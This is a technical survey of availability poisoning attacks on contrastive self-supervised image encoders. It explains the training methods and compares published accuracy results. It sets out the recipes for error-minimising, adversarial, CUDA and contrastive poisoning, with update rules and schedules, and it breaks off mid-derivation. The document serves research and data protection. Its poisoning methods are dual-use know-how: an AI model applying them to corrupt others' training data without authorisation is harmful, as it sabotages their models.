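# Availability poisoning of contrastive self-supervised learning

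## Contrastive learning, availability poisoning and how damage is measured

Availability poisoning means altering training data so that any model trained on it performs badly on ordinary inputs. With images, this normally means perturbing the pixels too faintly for a person to notice and leaving the labels unchanged. Researchers also call the practice indiscriminate poisoning, and the perturbed images unlearnable examples. The standard term is "attack", though the attacker is often the data's owner, who wants to publish photographs without letting strangers train models on them. He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, point to a company that gathered billions of face images without consent to build a recognition system. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, consider a social media company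 that perturbs its users' pictures before release so that scraped copies are useless to competitors.

Most of this work concerns supervised learning, where a network trains on images together with their labels. Contrastive learning instead trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector of numbers called features, without using labels. It makes the features of two altered copies of one image similar and, in most methods, those of different images dissimilar. Labels are used only afterwards, to fit a small classifier on the features. Whoever scrapes a data owner's images chooses the training method, and contrastive learning is an obvious alternative if supervised training fails. Wang, Zhu and Gao found in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) that most perturbations built for supervised learners do little against contrastive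 learning.

### Training an encoder without labels

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the simplest contrastive method to start with. Each training step takes a batch of N images and makes two "views" of each image. To make a view, the training program takes a random crop, resizes it, sometimes mirrors it, and applies random colour changes and blur. The encoder, usually a residual network (ResNet), turns each of the 2N views into a feature vector. A second, small network, the projection head, maps that vector to a shorter one, z, and the loss is computed on z. A gradient step then updates both the encoder and the head. After training, the user discards the head and keeps the encoder.

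For a view i and its partner j, the other view of the same image, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite vectors to 1 for vectors pointing the same way, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The sum covers the partner and the negatives, which are the 2(N−1) views of other images. This loss is a form of InfoNCE, the usual contrastive loss. It is low when a view is closer to its partner than to the negatives. SimCLR averages it over all partner pairs, counting each pair in both orders.

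In a batch of two images, for example, each view has one partner and two negatives. If the temperature is 0.5, the similarity to the partner is 0.9 and the similarity to each negative is 0.1, the numerator is exp(1.8), or about 6.05. The denominator is the numerator plus two terms of exp(0.2), about 1.22 each, for a total of 8.49. The ratio is 0.71, and the loss is its negative logarithm, about 0.34. If all three similarities were equal, the ratio would be one third and the loss about 1.10. A lower temperature exaggerates differences in similarity. At 0.07, the original similarities would give a loss of roughly 0.00002.

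A low loss does not guarantee useful features. Chen and colleagues noticed that two crops of one photograph usually share a colour distribution, and that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. A network can therefore match crops by colour and learn little about what the pictures show. An easy pattern that lowers the loss without the intended learning is called a shortcut, and random colour distortion blocks the colour shortcut. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Chen and colleagues increased colour distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength and added blur. The accuracy obtained from SimCLR's features rose from 59.6% to 64.5%, while the accuracy of a supervised network trained with the same changes fell from 77.0% to 75.4%. Contrastive training therefore uses much heavier augmentation (random alteration of the images) than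 supervised training, and a perturbation has an effect only if it survives all of that augmentation.

SimCLR's negatives come from the current batch, so a large supply of them needs a large batch; 8,192 images give 16,382 negatives per pair. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, removed that dependence. Their method, MoCo, stores the features of recent batches in a queue and uses those as negatives. The difficulty is that an encoder which changes quickly leaves the queue full of features that no longer compare well with new ones. MoCo therefore encodes the second view, and everything in the queue, with a momentum encoder, whose weights follow the main encoder's slowly:

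$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q$$

Gradients update only the main encoder. With m at its default of 0.999, each step moves the momentum encoder a thousandth of the way towards the main one.

BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), uses no negatives. An online network with an extra predictor block is trained to match the output of a second network on the other view. The second network's weights are a slow-moving average of the online network's weights. The loss is the squared distance between the two outputs after scaling both to unit length, which equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. This loss has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector and the loss is zero. Grill and colleagues did not observe collapse in their experiments.

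Chen and He (2020) then introduced SimSiam in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, describing it as "BYOL without the momentum encoder". One encoder handles both views, a predictor follows it on one side, and the training program treats the other side's output as a constant, an operation called stop-gradient. SimSiam's features gave 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet, but without stop-gradient the encoder collapsed and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the rate of random guessing.

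BYOL and SimSiam are not strictly contrastive, but poisoning studies test them alongside the other two methods, and all four train for agreement between two views of the same image. The numerical settings below come from He and colleagues, who used MoCo v2.

| Method | Negatives | Network for the second view | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | other views in the batch | the same encoder | InfoNCE, temperature 0.5 |
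| MoCo v2 | queue of stored features | momentum encoder, m = 0.99 | InfoNCE, temperature 0.2 |
| BYOL | none | momentum encoder, m = 0.999 | squared distance |
| SimSiam | none | the same encoder, with stop-gradient | negative cosine similarity |

These methods still appear in recent research outside photo classification. *PvP* (2025), on contrastive representations for humanoid robots, gives SimSiam's loss, and *MInCo* (2025), on reinforcement learning from images, also describes SimSiam. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) compares networks trained with SimCLR and SimSiam against human object recognition.

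### Alignment and uniformity

InfoNCE pulls partners together and pushes everything else apart, and it helps to measure the two effects separately. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, supplied the measures. Let f be an encoder whose outputs have length 1, so that every image lands somewhere on a unit sphere. Then

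$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}}\, \|f(x)-f(y)\|_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\, e^{-2\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2^2}$$

In the first formula, x and y are two views of one image, and in the second they are independent draws from the data. Lower values are better for both formulas. Wang and Isola leave the exponent in the first and the factor in the second adjustable. Both are 2 here, as in the definitions that Wang and colleagues use for poisoned encoders.

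For unit vectors, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the similarity, so in the worked example it is 0.2 between partners and 1.8 to each negative. Neither the alignment loss nor the uniformity loss is very informative alone, because a collapsed encoder has the best possible alignment loss, 0, and the worst possible uniformity loss, log 1 = 0.

The connection with InfoNCE is a theorem. As the number of negatives M grows without limit, Wang and Isola prove that the loss minus log M converges to

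$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}}\, f(x)^{\top} f(y) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^{\top} f(x)/\tau}$$

Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and a perfectly even spread over the sphere minimises the second, provided an encoder can achieve it. On a finite dataset no encoder can do both perfectly, because perfect alignment maps all views of an image to one point and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere. Training therefore reaches a compromise between alignment and even spread. Both losses also depend on which images are used to compute them, and an encoder that aligns perturbed images well may align clean ones badly.

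### What the attacker may do

Availability poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on clean inputs in general. Targeted poisoning alters training data so that the model misclassifies one chosen input. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only on inputs that carry a trigger pattern. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) uses the term "generalization attacks" for what most papers call availability attacks, and distinguishes them from integrity attacks, which target specific test images.

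Fowl and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a problem with two levels. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to each training image, the victim (whoever trains on the result) fits a network F, and the attacker wants that network's loss on fresh clean data to be as high as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\, \mathcal{L}\big(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

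An exact solution would require differentiating through the victim's entire training run for every adjustment to the perturbations. This is infeasible for deep networks, so practical attacks solve an easier substitute problem.

Studies make fairly similar assumptions about the attacker and the victim. The attacker can see the training images and change their pixels but not their labels. The victim alone chooses the architecture, starting weights and training procedure. Tests by He and colleagues include both an attacker who knows the victim's contrastive method and one who does not. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) also assume in *Unlearnable Examples* that the attacker can change the images only once, before release. The names of these roles vary between papers. Huang and colleagues call the party that adds the noise the defender, while Wang and colleagues call it the data publisher and call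 the victim the data collector.

The usual perturbation budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm, so no colour value of any pixel may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Random noise of that size does little harm by itself. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images with such noise and still got 90.52% accuracy, against 94.56% on clean images. For SimCLR, He and colleagues report 90.4% with random noise and 91.8% without it. If a poison lowers accuracy by more than a few points, the extra damage must therefore come from the structure of the perturbation.

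The default setting generously lets the attacker perturb the whole training set. Earlier attacks on simpler models, such as support vector machines, often altered only a small share of the data. Fowl and colleagues justify the change with the example of a platform that controls everything it releases, while He and colleagues give the examples of a hospital sharing pathology slides and a weather service sharing satellite images. The default suits a private individual much less well, since one person's photographs are only part of a scraped collection. Huang and colleagues assume the owner holds only part of the victim's data, but their main comparisons perturb all of it. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) still treats full coverage as the standard setting, but notes that in practice only part of the data may be protected.

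Perturbations can be sample-wise or class-wise. A sample-wise attack computes a separate perturbation for each image, so CIFAR-10 needs 50,000 of them. A class-wise attack adds one perturbation to every image of a class, so it needs only ten. The class-wise form takes less computation and ties the noise directly to the label, which gives a supervised network an obvious shortcut. Huang and colleagues found that even random class-wise noise kept a network from learning useful content later in training, although stopping training early avoided this. However, class-wise noise is easier to expose because it repeats, and the attacker must know the labels even when the victim trains without them.

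### Two recipes for supervised victims

Error minimisation is the recipe behind the original unlearnable examples of Huang and colleagues. It looks for noise that makes the training loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker alternates between the two minimisations. After a few training steps for the network, the attacker adjusts each image by repeated small moves against the gradient of the loss,

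$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'_t),\,y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π clips the result back into the budget. This is projected gradient descent. The process ends once the network's error on the perturbed images falls below a set threshold. A victim who later trains on them finds the loss already easy to reduce through the noise, and little pressure remains to learn from the picture itself. With sample-wise noise, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.77% to 19.93% on clean test images. Class-wise noise took it to 16.42%.

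Error maximisation, or adversarial poisoning, goes the other way. Fowl and colleagues first train a network on clean data, freeze its weights θ*, and then look for perturbations that make this fixed network as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\big)$$

A class-targeted variant instead minimises the loss towards a chosen wrong label g(y), where g maps each class to a different one. The untargeted version reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 66.56%; untargeted poisons reduced it to 36.63% and class-targeted poisons to 1.45%.

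Accuracy below chance suggests that the victim model learns something systematically wrong, and a relabelling experiment supports this. Fowl and colleagues gave each perturbed image the label the frozen network predicted for it. Models trained on the relabelled set did almost as well as models trained on clean images. The perturbations therefore contain real features of other classes, and the damage comes from pairing those features with the original labels.

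The two papers disagree on whether sample-wise error-maximising noise prevents learning. Huang and colleagues reported that networks learned despite it, but they optimised the noise for 20 gradient steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and augmented the images during optimisation. This may explain the different results, and it is a reason to check how thoroughly a study optimised a poison before accepting that it failed.

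Both recipes depend on a loss that contains the label y. A victim that uses contrastive learning never computes that loss while training the encoder, and attacks designed for contrastive training use a contrastive loss instead.

### The linear probe

A supervised classifier can be tested for accuracy directly, but an encoder outputs only features. Experimenters therefore add a linear probe, a single linear layer trained to predict labels from the frozen encoder's features, and measure how often the encoder and probe together classify clean test images correctly. Good features let a linear layer separate the classes. Papers differ in which of two kinds of data they use to train the probe.

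He and colleagues use a clean probe. They train the encoder contrastively on the poisoned images, then train the linear layer on unperturbed labelled images. This matches a victim who pretrains on scraped data and then applies the encoder to a task that has its own data. They also take encoders trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 and probe them on other clean datasets. Wang and colleagues use a poisoned probe, training the linear layer on perturbed images too. They argue that a collector who scrapes only protected images has no clean images to train the layer on.

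The two probes measure different kinds of damage. An encoder can place perturbed and clean images in different regions of feature space while keeping the classes separable within each. On such an encoder, a clean probe scores well, but a poisoned probe scores badly because its boundaries are fitted to the perturbed images' region. Some attacks therefore look far weaker under a clean probe. Either probe is a valid choice, but a score is hard to interpret if the probe isn't named.

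A probe can beat chance even when the encoder has learned nothing. Grill and colleagues got 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet from a randomly initialised network, fourteen times the rate of guessing. A poisoned encoder that scores 40% on CIFAR-10 may therefore have learned less than the gap between 40% and the 10% chance rate suggests, so it is safer to compare its score with the clean SimCLR baseline of about 92%.

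Since the victim can switch methods, Wang and colleagues rank attacks by worst-case accuracy, the highest clean-test accuracy that any candidate training method reaches on the poisoned data. They prefer it to an average because one very low accuracy can pull an average down. For example, an attack that holds supervised training to 10% but leaves SimCLR at 90% has an average accuracy of 50% and a worst-case accuracy of 90%. A victim who tries both methods would lose almost no accuracy.

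## Transfer tests: poisons made for supervised learners against contrastive training

Several well-known poisons come close to this example. A transfer test takes a poison made for a supervised victim, trains a contrastive encoder on it without adapting the poison, and measures a linear probe's accuracy on clean images. He et al. ran this test on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 for both attacker and victim. Error-minimising noise, the original unlearnable examples, reduced a supervised victim's accuracy to 19.9% but left SimCLR at 91.3%, half a point below its accuracy when trained on clean images. Random noise of the same size lowered SimCLR's accuracy slightly more. Adversarial poisoning reduced supervised accuracy to 8.7% and left SimCLR at 81.5%. MoCo and BYOL reached about 91% with error-minimising noise and about 80% with adversarial poisoning.

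Some supervised poisons also work against contrastive learning, so He and colleagues go too far when they conclude from these two poisons that a victim can evade all earlier supervised attacks by switching to it. Wang and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 under sixteen attacks, thirteen of them made without a contrastive loss. Ten of the thirteen left accuracy between 86.1% and 90.6%, against 91.3% on clean images. The other three, all adversarial, lowered it much further. Targeted and untargeted adversarial poisons reduced accuracy to 48.4% and 41.5%, and self-ensemble protection, which computes adversarial perturbations from several checkpoints of a training run, reduced it to 37.3%. The three attacks that used a contrastive loss reduced accuracy to between 31.4% and 48.1%, so the best supervised poisons were about as damaging as those made with a contrastive loss. Self-ensemble protection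 also reduced the accuracy of MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam to between 35.8% and 42.8%.

Two other studies found intermediate results for adversarial poisoning. Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) measured a SimCLR accuracy of 75.33% in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, and Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024) measured 75.77% in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*. Wang and colleagues' figures are low partly because they used a poisoned probe. Of the supervised methods that Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested, CUDA transferred best, leaving SimCLR at 66.58%. CUDA blurs the images of each class with a different filter.

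| Poison (SimCLR accuracy on CIFAR-10, %) | He and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Huang, Styborski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 91.3 | 91.18 | 90.55 |
| Error-minimising | 91.3 | 89.0 | 88.81 | 88.45 |
| Robust error-minimising | – | 88.6 | – | 86.70 |
| Synthetic linearly separable | – | 90.6 | – | 88.87 |
| Autoregressive | – | 88.8 | – | 86.86 |
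| One-pixel | – | 86.7 | – | 87.79 |
| Adversarial | 81.5 | 48.4 targeted, 41.5 untargeted | 75.33 | 75.77 |
| Self-ensemble | – | 37.3 | – | – |
| CUDA | – | – | – | 66.58 |

The studies agree closely on everything except adversarial poisoning, whose transfer varies considerably outside CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues found that the targeted version lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 63.9% to 25.6% on CIFAR-100. On Mini-ImageNet, which has larger images, it lowered SimCLR's accuracy only from 55.3% to 48.9%, though it still held supervised training to 11.5%. Liu and colleagues found a bigger drop on their own version of Mini-ImageNet, from 68.03% to 46.90%.

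On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Huang, Styborski and colleagues report in their table that SimCLR reaches 26.12% accuracy under CUDA, against 70.96% on clean images. Their text gives 21.89%, probably by mistake, since that is also CUDA's supervised score on CIFAR-10. Error-minimising noise (50.02%) and adversarial poisoning (41.80%) appear to transfer much better than on CIFAR-10, but the researchers generated these two poisons for only a fifth of the images, and a smaller training set would lower accuracy on its own.

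### The label explanation

He and colleagues argue that supervised poisons fail because their noise clusters by class label, while contrastive training never uses the labels. The clustering is well established. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took the perturbations from several attacks, gave each one the label of its image, and fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone. It reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimising noise, targeted adversarial noise and two other attacks, and 91.5% on untargeted adversarial noise. The same kind of model reached only 49.9% on the clean images. The classes of noise are therefore almost linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary in pixel space nearly separates them, and a network can predict the label far more easily from the noise than from the picture.

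Yu and colleagues then tested whether separability is enough to make a poison work. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around the corners, expanded every coordinate into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and added the scaled-down result to the images. Generating this noise takes under three seconds and requires no network or image data. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images scored 13.54%, compared with 94.69% when trained on clean data. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) still uses this idea, designing perturbations that linear models can easily associate with class labels.

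If separable noise works because it is easy to match with a label, it should have little effect on a learner without labels. The results in the table support this. In both studies that tried the synthetic noise, SimCLR had higher accuracy under it than under any other attack.

The contrastive loss itself gives one good reason to doubt that missing labels are the full explanation, though. With a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, each view has 1,022 negatives, of which about 100 show the same class. A pattern shared by a class can't distinguish a view's partner from those 100, but it could distinguish it from the other 900 or so. That would lower InfoNCE considerably, so a class pattern should also be a useful shortcut for SimCLR, provided it survives into both views. When He and colleagues optimise their own class-wise attack against the contrastive loss, it does lower SimCLR's accuracy to 68.0%.

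Liu and colleagues supply more direct evidence. Among their victims is supervised contrastive learning, a method that uses labels to decide which images should have similar features. Error-minimising noise left it at 89.04%, almost the same as SimCLR. Giving the loss access to labels did not make the poison work. (It did help adversarial poisoning, which left 60.62% with labels and 75.33% without.)

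The poisoned probe in the tests by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Its linear layer uses labels, so if the encoder passed on class-clustered noise, the layer could rely on that noise and would then fail on clean images. It classified clean images well under ten of the thirteen attacks, most likely because those encoders had largely discarded the noise before any label was used.

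### The augmentation explanation

Supervised training on CIFAR-10 normally augments images only with small shifts and mirroring. Contrastive training uses heavier crops, changes colours and converts some views to greyscale. A shortcut that these operations erase or scramble can't help the model match two views of an image.

Greyscale conversion, for example, replaces the three colour values of a pixel with 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. If a perturbation raises red by 6 and lowers green by 3, the grey value changes by 0.299 × 6 − 0.587 × 3, or about 0.03 on a scale of 255, so the conversion effectively removes the perturbation. Because the conversion is applied at random, one view may be grey while its partner keeps its colours, and the model then can't use a colour pattern to match them.

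Some of the evidence comes from supervised networks. In *CUDA*, Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023) tested robust error-minimising noise, a variant built to withstand adversarial training. It limited an ordinary supervised network to 27.09% accuracy. Converting all the images to greyscale raised accuracy to 70.76%, which means much of the poison's effect depended on colour.

Cropping removes other patterns. When Yu and colleagues drew a separate value for every pixel instead of using patches, their synthetic noise stopped working under ordinary cropping and mirroring, even against supervised training. In tests by Huang, Styborski and colleagues, the one-pixel attack, which changes a single pixel consistently, limited supervised accuracy to 27.24% on CIFAR-10 but only to 51.00% on ImageNet-100. They attribute the difference to the resized crops they used on the larger images.

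The most useful test on a contrastive victim is an ablation by Wang and colleagues. They kept the supervised error-minimising recipe, labels included, and changed only the augmentations that the attacker applies while optimising the noise. Each augmentation was switched on separately:

| Augmentation used while making the noise | SimCLR accuracy, error-minimising (%) | SimCLR accuracy, targeted adversarial (%) |
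|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 83.5 | 52.3 |
| Resized crop only | 88.7 | 44.9 |
| Colour change only | 79.4 | 52.9 |
| Greyscale only | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| All three | 52.4 | 39.1 |

For error-minimising noise, most of the gain comes from greyscale. When the attacker has to find noise that survives greyscale, a poison made with a purely supervised loss damages an encoder trained without labels. This is evidence against the view that supervised poisons fail simply because contrastive training has no labels. Cropping alone made the noise slightly weaker, so "strong augmentation" is too broad a description of the obstacle.

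Wang and colleagues also describe greyscale as suppressing low-frequency shortcuts, which are patterns that vary slowly across an image, such as broad patches of colour. They observe that their modified noise has finer, more complicated patterns than the original, but this observation rests on pictures of the perturbations and is weaker evidence than the ablation. The greyscale formula does not remove low frequencies as such, since a broad patch of extra brightness would survive it. The vulnerable patterns are probably those that are both smooth and mainly a matter of colour.

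The two explanations are compatible. An attacker using a label-based loss has no reason to look beyond the easiest pattern linked to the labels, and mild augmentation does little to disrupt that pattern. The augmentation used in contrastive training then removes it. For error-minimising noise, the ablation suggests that augmentation matters more than the loss.

### Why adversarial noise partly survives

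Adversarial perturbations come from a network already trained to recognise the classes, and the relabelling experiment by Fowl and colleagues showed that they contain usable features of other classes. Contrastive augmentations are chosen to preserve such features, which would explain why some of the noise survives them. This explanation is partly inference, but several measurements fit it.

Converting images to greyscale barely weakens adversarial poisons. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it raised a supervised victim's accuracy under targeted adversarial poisoning only from 9.5% to 11.4%. In the ablation, optimising adversarial noise through greyscale also made almost no difference, presumably because the noise already survived the conversion. Optimising through resized crops did help. Adversarial poisons also produce a larger difference between the features of clean and perturbed images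 than the ten failed attacks do.

Liu and colleagues tracked the linear layer's training under several attacks that each combined a supervised poison with a contrastive one. When the supervised poison was error-minimising noise made on a separate network, accuracy on the poisoned training images stayed close to accuracy on clean test images throughout. When it was adversarial noise, training accuracy stayed near 100% while clean accuracy ended at 56.52%. The encoder had evidently kept enough of the adversarial noise for the linear layer to rely on it.

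Wang and colleagues found that a clean probe recovers much of the accuracy lost to adversarial and self-ensemble poisons, but makes little difference for two of the attacks built on a contrastive loss. Despite its low score, then, an encoder trained on adversarial noise still holds useful information about clean images that a victim with some clean labelled data can use.

### How CUDA works

CUDA stands for Convolution-based Unlearnable Dataset. It needs no network and no optimisation. The attacker draws one small square filter for each class from a private random seed. One randomly chosen entry of the filter is 1, and the others are random numbers between 0 and a blur parameter. Every image x of class y then becomes

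$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x * s_y}{\max(x * s_y)}$$

where s_y is the filter of that class and ∗ is convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood. The division keeps values between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, Sadasivan and colleagues use 3-by-3 filters and a blur parameter of 0.3. The eight smaller entries then add up to 1.2 on average, so slightly under half of each new pixel comes from one original pixel and the rest from its neighbours. Processing the whole dataset takes about 11 seconds.

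Controls on supervised victims show that the damage comes from the link between filter and class. When Sadasivan and colleagues blurred every training image with the same filter, a ResNet-18 still reached 90.47% accuracy on clean test images, but one trained with a different filter for each class reached 18.48%. The second network had learned to recognise little besides the blur, scoring 99.91% on test images blurred with the correct class filters and 2.53% when each class received another class's filter.

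Huang, Styborski and colleagues analyse how this bias arises by following one training step of a network's first layer. After the step, the layer's response to a blurred image contains a term for each class, which combines the image's own filter with that class's filter. For the image's own class, the combined filter peaks at the centre, so details stay in place. For any other class, the peak is usually off-centre, with a probability of about 99% for the 9-by-9 filters used on ImageNet-100, so details shift. The analysis covers a single step and leaves out augmentation, so it doesn't explain the transfer to SimCLR.

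They offer a simpler reason for the transfer, which is that the filter affects the whole image, so cropping, mirroring and colour shifts don't remove its effect. Any crop of a blurred image is also blurred. Greyscale is a weighted sum of the three colour channels, so it preserves the blur if all three pass through the same filter. Sadasivan and colleagues found that a supervised network trained on greyscale CUDA images still reached only 20.12% accuracy. In their plots, the CUDA perturbations were also not linearly separable, unlike those of earlier attacks, because the change to each pixel depends on the picture and is largest along edges. CUDA depends on labels as much as any supervised poison does, but it still harms an encoder trained without them.

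Some of CUDA's advantage over additive noise may come from changing the images more. CUDA does not keep to the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, and its blur is visible. On ImageNet-100, Huang, Styborski and colleagues measured a structural similarity of 0.561 between CUDA images and the originals, where 1 means identical.

### Untuned attacks and robustness

If a poison fails a transfer test against SimCLR, a data owner knows it won't stop a scraper who switches to SimCLR. The failure is much weaker evidence about contrastive learning's robustness, because the attacker never tried to defeat it. When Wang and colleagues raised the augmentation strength used to make error-minimising noise from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 64.1%, 56.7% and 52.4%. The victim's training method and the pixel budget stayed the same. Much of SimCLR's apparent robustness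 to this attack therefore came from a mismatch between the augmentations the attacker prepared for and those the victim used.

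## Attack experiments: perturbations optimised against the contrastive loss

An attacker who expects the victim to use contrastive learning can avoid that mismatch by optimising the noise against the contrastive loss, with the augmentations used in contrastive training. Contrastive Poisoning, by He and colleagues, was the first availability attack of this kind. It adapts the error-minimising method of Huang and colleagues to training without labels.

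### The joint minimisation

The attacker trains an encoder and a set of perturbations together:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\min_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\; x_1+\delta(x_1),\,\dots,\,x_B+\delta(x_B)\big)\Big]$$

Here x_1 to x_B are a random batch of clean images, f_θ is the attacker's encoder, δ(x) is the perturbation for image x, and ε is the limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value. The loss L_CL depends on which contrastive method the attacker picks. It is InfoNCE for SimCLR or MoCo and the squared distance for BYOL. InfoNCE compares each view with the views of other images, so changing one image's perturbation alters the loss of the whole batch, whereas in the supervised recipe each image has its own loss term.

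An attacker can harm the victim's encoder by lowering the same loss that the victim is trying to lower, because the victim sees the loss only on perturbed images and the attacker wants poor performance on clean ones. Suppose each image carries a faint pattern that survives cropping and recolouring and differs from the patterns on most other images. An encoder that detects the pattern can match two views without recognising anything in the picture. The loss falls, and training then does little to make the encoder learn shapes or textures, just as with supervised error-minimising noise.

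Once the attacker has fixed the perturbations, the victim solves only the encoder half of the joint problem. The attacker's own encoder, which has learned to use the noise, is therefore one good solution, and the attack works if the victim's training produces a similar encoder. The formula doesn't guarantee this. It also contains no term for clean images, so noise that lowered the loss by making real features easier to detect would satisfy it equally well. Only experiments can show whether the resulting encoder is bad.

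Maximising the loss works much less well. In an earlier version of their paper, He and colleagues also tested adversarial poisoning against a contrastive encoder. They trained the encoder, then perturbed the images with 200 projected gradient steps. SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL victims kept between 80.2% and 84.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no lower than with adversarial noise made for supervised learners. This is probably because adversarial noise works by mismatching features and labels, and contrastive training uses no labels.

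### The alternating algorithm

The attacker can't solve for the encoder and the noise in one step, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. **Update the encoder.** For T_θ steps, draw a batch, add the current perturbations, and take an ordinary gradient step on the encoder's weights.
2. **Update the noise.** For T_δ batches, hold the encoder fixed and take T_p signed steps on each image's perturbation.
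3. **Repeat** for T rounds, then add the final perturbations to the images and release them.

The signed step is the one from the supervised recipe, with the contrastive loss in place of the supervised loss:

$$\delta(x_i) \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta(x_i) - \eta_\delta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}})\big)$$

The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so every colour value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, η_δ. He and colleagues set η_δ to 0.8/255, a tenth of the 8/255 budget. If a perturbation is at +7.6 on the 0 to 255 scale and the step adds 0.8, the projection Π reduces the result from 8.4 to 8.

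For class-wise noise, the attacker keeps one perturbation per class and adds up the gradients of all images with that label before taking the sign:

$$\delta(y) \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta(y) - \eta_\delta\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\nabla_{\delta_i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\Big)\Big)$$

In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, about 51 images contribute to each class's step. The two forms use different schedules:

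| Setting | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds, T | 600 | 200 |
| Encoder steps per round, T_θ | 100 | 20 |
| Noise batches per round, T_δ | 100 | 20 |
| Signed steps per batch, T_p | 5 | 1 |

A hundred batches of 512 images cover CIFAR-10 about once, so the sample-wise attack updates each image's perturbation roughly 3,000 times, compared with 250 for the supervised poison of Fowl and colleagues. Sample-wise noise needs many updates because it has about 154 million values to set for CIFAR-10, compared with 30,720 for class-wise noise.

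Class-wise noise instead needs frequent switching between updating the encoder and updating the noise. Many images update the same perturbation in every batch, so a long run of updates against a fixed encoder would fit the noise to that encoder alone. The shortcut has to remain useful as the victim's encoder changes throughout training. The earlier version of the paper reverses the numbers of rounds, giving 200 for sample-wise noise and 600 for class-wise noise.

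The attack takes a lot of compute. He et al. needed 8 to 12 hours on four Titan Xp graphics cards to poison a CIFAR dataset and 20 to 30 hours on four V100 cards for ImageNet-100, slightly longer than the victim's own training takes. Wang et al. measured 48 hours for the SimCLR version on a single RTX 3090, which they attribute to the large batches and long training that contrastive losses require.

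### Gradients through the augmentations

The encoder receives only augmented views of a perturbed image, so to compute how changing the noise would affect the loss, the attacker has to differentiate through both the augmentations and the encoder. This is possible because every augmentation in these methods is differentiable.

Brightness adjustment is the simplest case. It multiplies the image I by a random factor r, so the output is O = rI. Each output value depends only on the input value at the same position and in the same colour channel, and the derivative there is r. Both views contain the perturbation, so their contributions add up. For the noise at one position p,

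$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \delta_p} = r_1\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial O^{(1)}_p} + r_2\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial O^{(2)}_p}$$

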